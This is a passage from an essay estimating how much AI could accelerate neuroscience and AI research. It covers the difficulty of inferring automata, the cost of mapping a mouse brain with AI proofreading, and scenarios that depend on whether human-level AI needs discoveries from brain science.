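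A simple machine shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a box has two buttons, a lamp and ten hidden states. Each state determines whether the lamp is on and which state each button leads to. There are 10²⁰ ways to arrange the next states and 2¹⁰ ways to set the lamp, so there are about 10²³ possible machines. In 1978 Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest machine that fits a given record of button presses and lamp readings is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every such record, and most computer scientists think none exists.

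The proof by Rich and colleagues likewise depends on assumptions that real science may not meet:

- The scientist has to work from observed behaviour. Neuroscientists can also look inside the brain and change what they find there.
- The method has to work for every possible set of behaviours. Human minds may have a structure that makes them much easier to explain than the hardest cases.
- The scientist needs a theory that fits. An approximate theory may be much easier to find, and can still be useful.
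- The results about intractability, like Gold's, rely on the widely believed but unproved assumption that certain problems have no fast solution.

Experiments can make a large difference. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed how to identify a box like this one quickly. Someone using her method chooses which buttons to press and, after each wrong guess about how the box works, is given a sequence of presses that exposes the mistake. Cognitive scientists can also choose their experiments, but they have to find the mistakes in their theories themselves.

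Such a limit would apply to human scientists as well as AI, and they have still made some progress. The proof also matters less to engineers, who don't need the true theory of human memory. They only need a method that lets a network keep its skills, even if people remember in some other way.

### Mapping brains

Tracing neurons shows most clearly how much AI can save in neuroscience. The 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain put the cost of human proofreading far above the cost of imaging. Google has since released PATHFINDER, which learned from thousands of verified neurons what real ones look like and rejects implausible joins. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If proofreading costs fell by the same factor, the estimate would change as follows:

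| | 2023 estimate | With 80 times less proofreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | About $90–260 million |
| Total | $7.2–21.3 billion | About $290–560 million |

The total cost falls by a factor of only 25 to 38, because imaging costs as much as before. Imaging would still take about five years with 20 electron microscopes. A laboratory could buy 100 microscopes and finish in one year, so this part of the wait depends largely on money. Expansion microscopy, which uses a polymer to swell brain tissue to about 20 times its normal size, may also make imaging cheaper by allowing laboratories to use light microscopes, but that saving would not come from AI.

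Recording a living brain is harder to speed up. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google spent five years and made hundreds of attempts to record a zebrafish larva's brain and then map that same brain. They recorded about 70,000 neurons, and proofreading was still under way when Schons wrote about the project.

Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply through work with dozens of interdependent steps. If an experiment has 30 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole experiment works about 21% of the time. If AI makes five of those steps perfectly reliable, the figure rises only to about 28%. Most of the other steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can go.

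Even a cheap map of a dead brain would not show the rule the brain used to learn, so researchers would probably still need recordings and experiments on living animals.

### If AI needs brain science

Suppose human-level AI requires a result about memory that neuroscientists would need 40 years to find at their present pace, and that 24 of those years are spent on reading, planning, building software and analysis, and 16 on animal experiments that must be done one after another. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the wait falls to 18.4 years, and speeding up that part further can't bring it below 16. If AI also chooses experiments so well that half as many are enough, the wait falls to 10.4 years.

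The wait could be much shorter if existing data contain the answer. AI systems can read far more papers than any person and connect findings that nobody has put together, as Google's Co-Scientist did with the bacterial DNA. But they can't get a result from reading if it depends on a measurement that nobody has made.

Neuroscientists might also need only to narrow the search enough for automated AI research to finish it. In the earlier example of 12 mechanisms that work only together, engineers faced a trillion combinations of designs, which a laboratory testing a million a year would need a million years to get through. If brain research cut the choice to three designs for each mechanism, 531,441 combinations would remain, and the laboratory could test them all in about six months. Brain science would still be indispensable in this case, but it wouldn't have to explain the brain completely.

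The laboratories' measures of AI R&D would be a poor guide to progress in this scenario. Agents could make training cheaper and raise benchmark scores for years without producing the missing ability. The agents' work would still help indirectly by giving neuroscientists better tools.

Starting the slow experiments early would also make sense. Better AI in 2030 could analyse five years of recordings in a few days, but only if someone had begun recording in 2025. Long studies of memory and large brain-imaging projects are therefore worth more to someone who expects rapid progress in AI, as long as later methods can still make good use of the data.

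### If AI doesn't need brain science

Now suppose that better algorithms, data and compute are enough to reach human-level AI, and that people working at today's pace would need ten more years. The wait falls to about 8.3 years if AI makes research on algorithms 1.2 times as fast, and to five if AI doubles the pace. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI apply directly to this case. So does the 15% threshold, because a return above it could make the pace keep rising even without more researchers or chips.

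Factories could then become the main cause of delay. If the algorithms are ready in five years but the necessary chips and power stations take six, human-level AI will take six years. Further automation of AI research would help only if it reduced the compute the algorithms need.

Faster neuroscience could still make AI cheaper, for example by showing how the brain runs on 20 watts. But engineers wouldn't have to wait for it, and human-level AI might arrive before neuroscientists work out how mice remember a maze. Neuroscience would then get most of its help from AI after AI reached human level, as Amodei assumes when he predicts a century of progress in biology within a decade.
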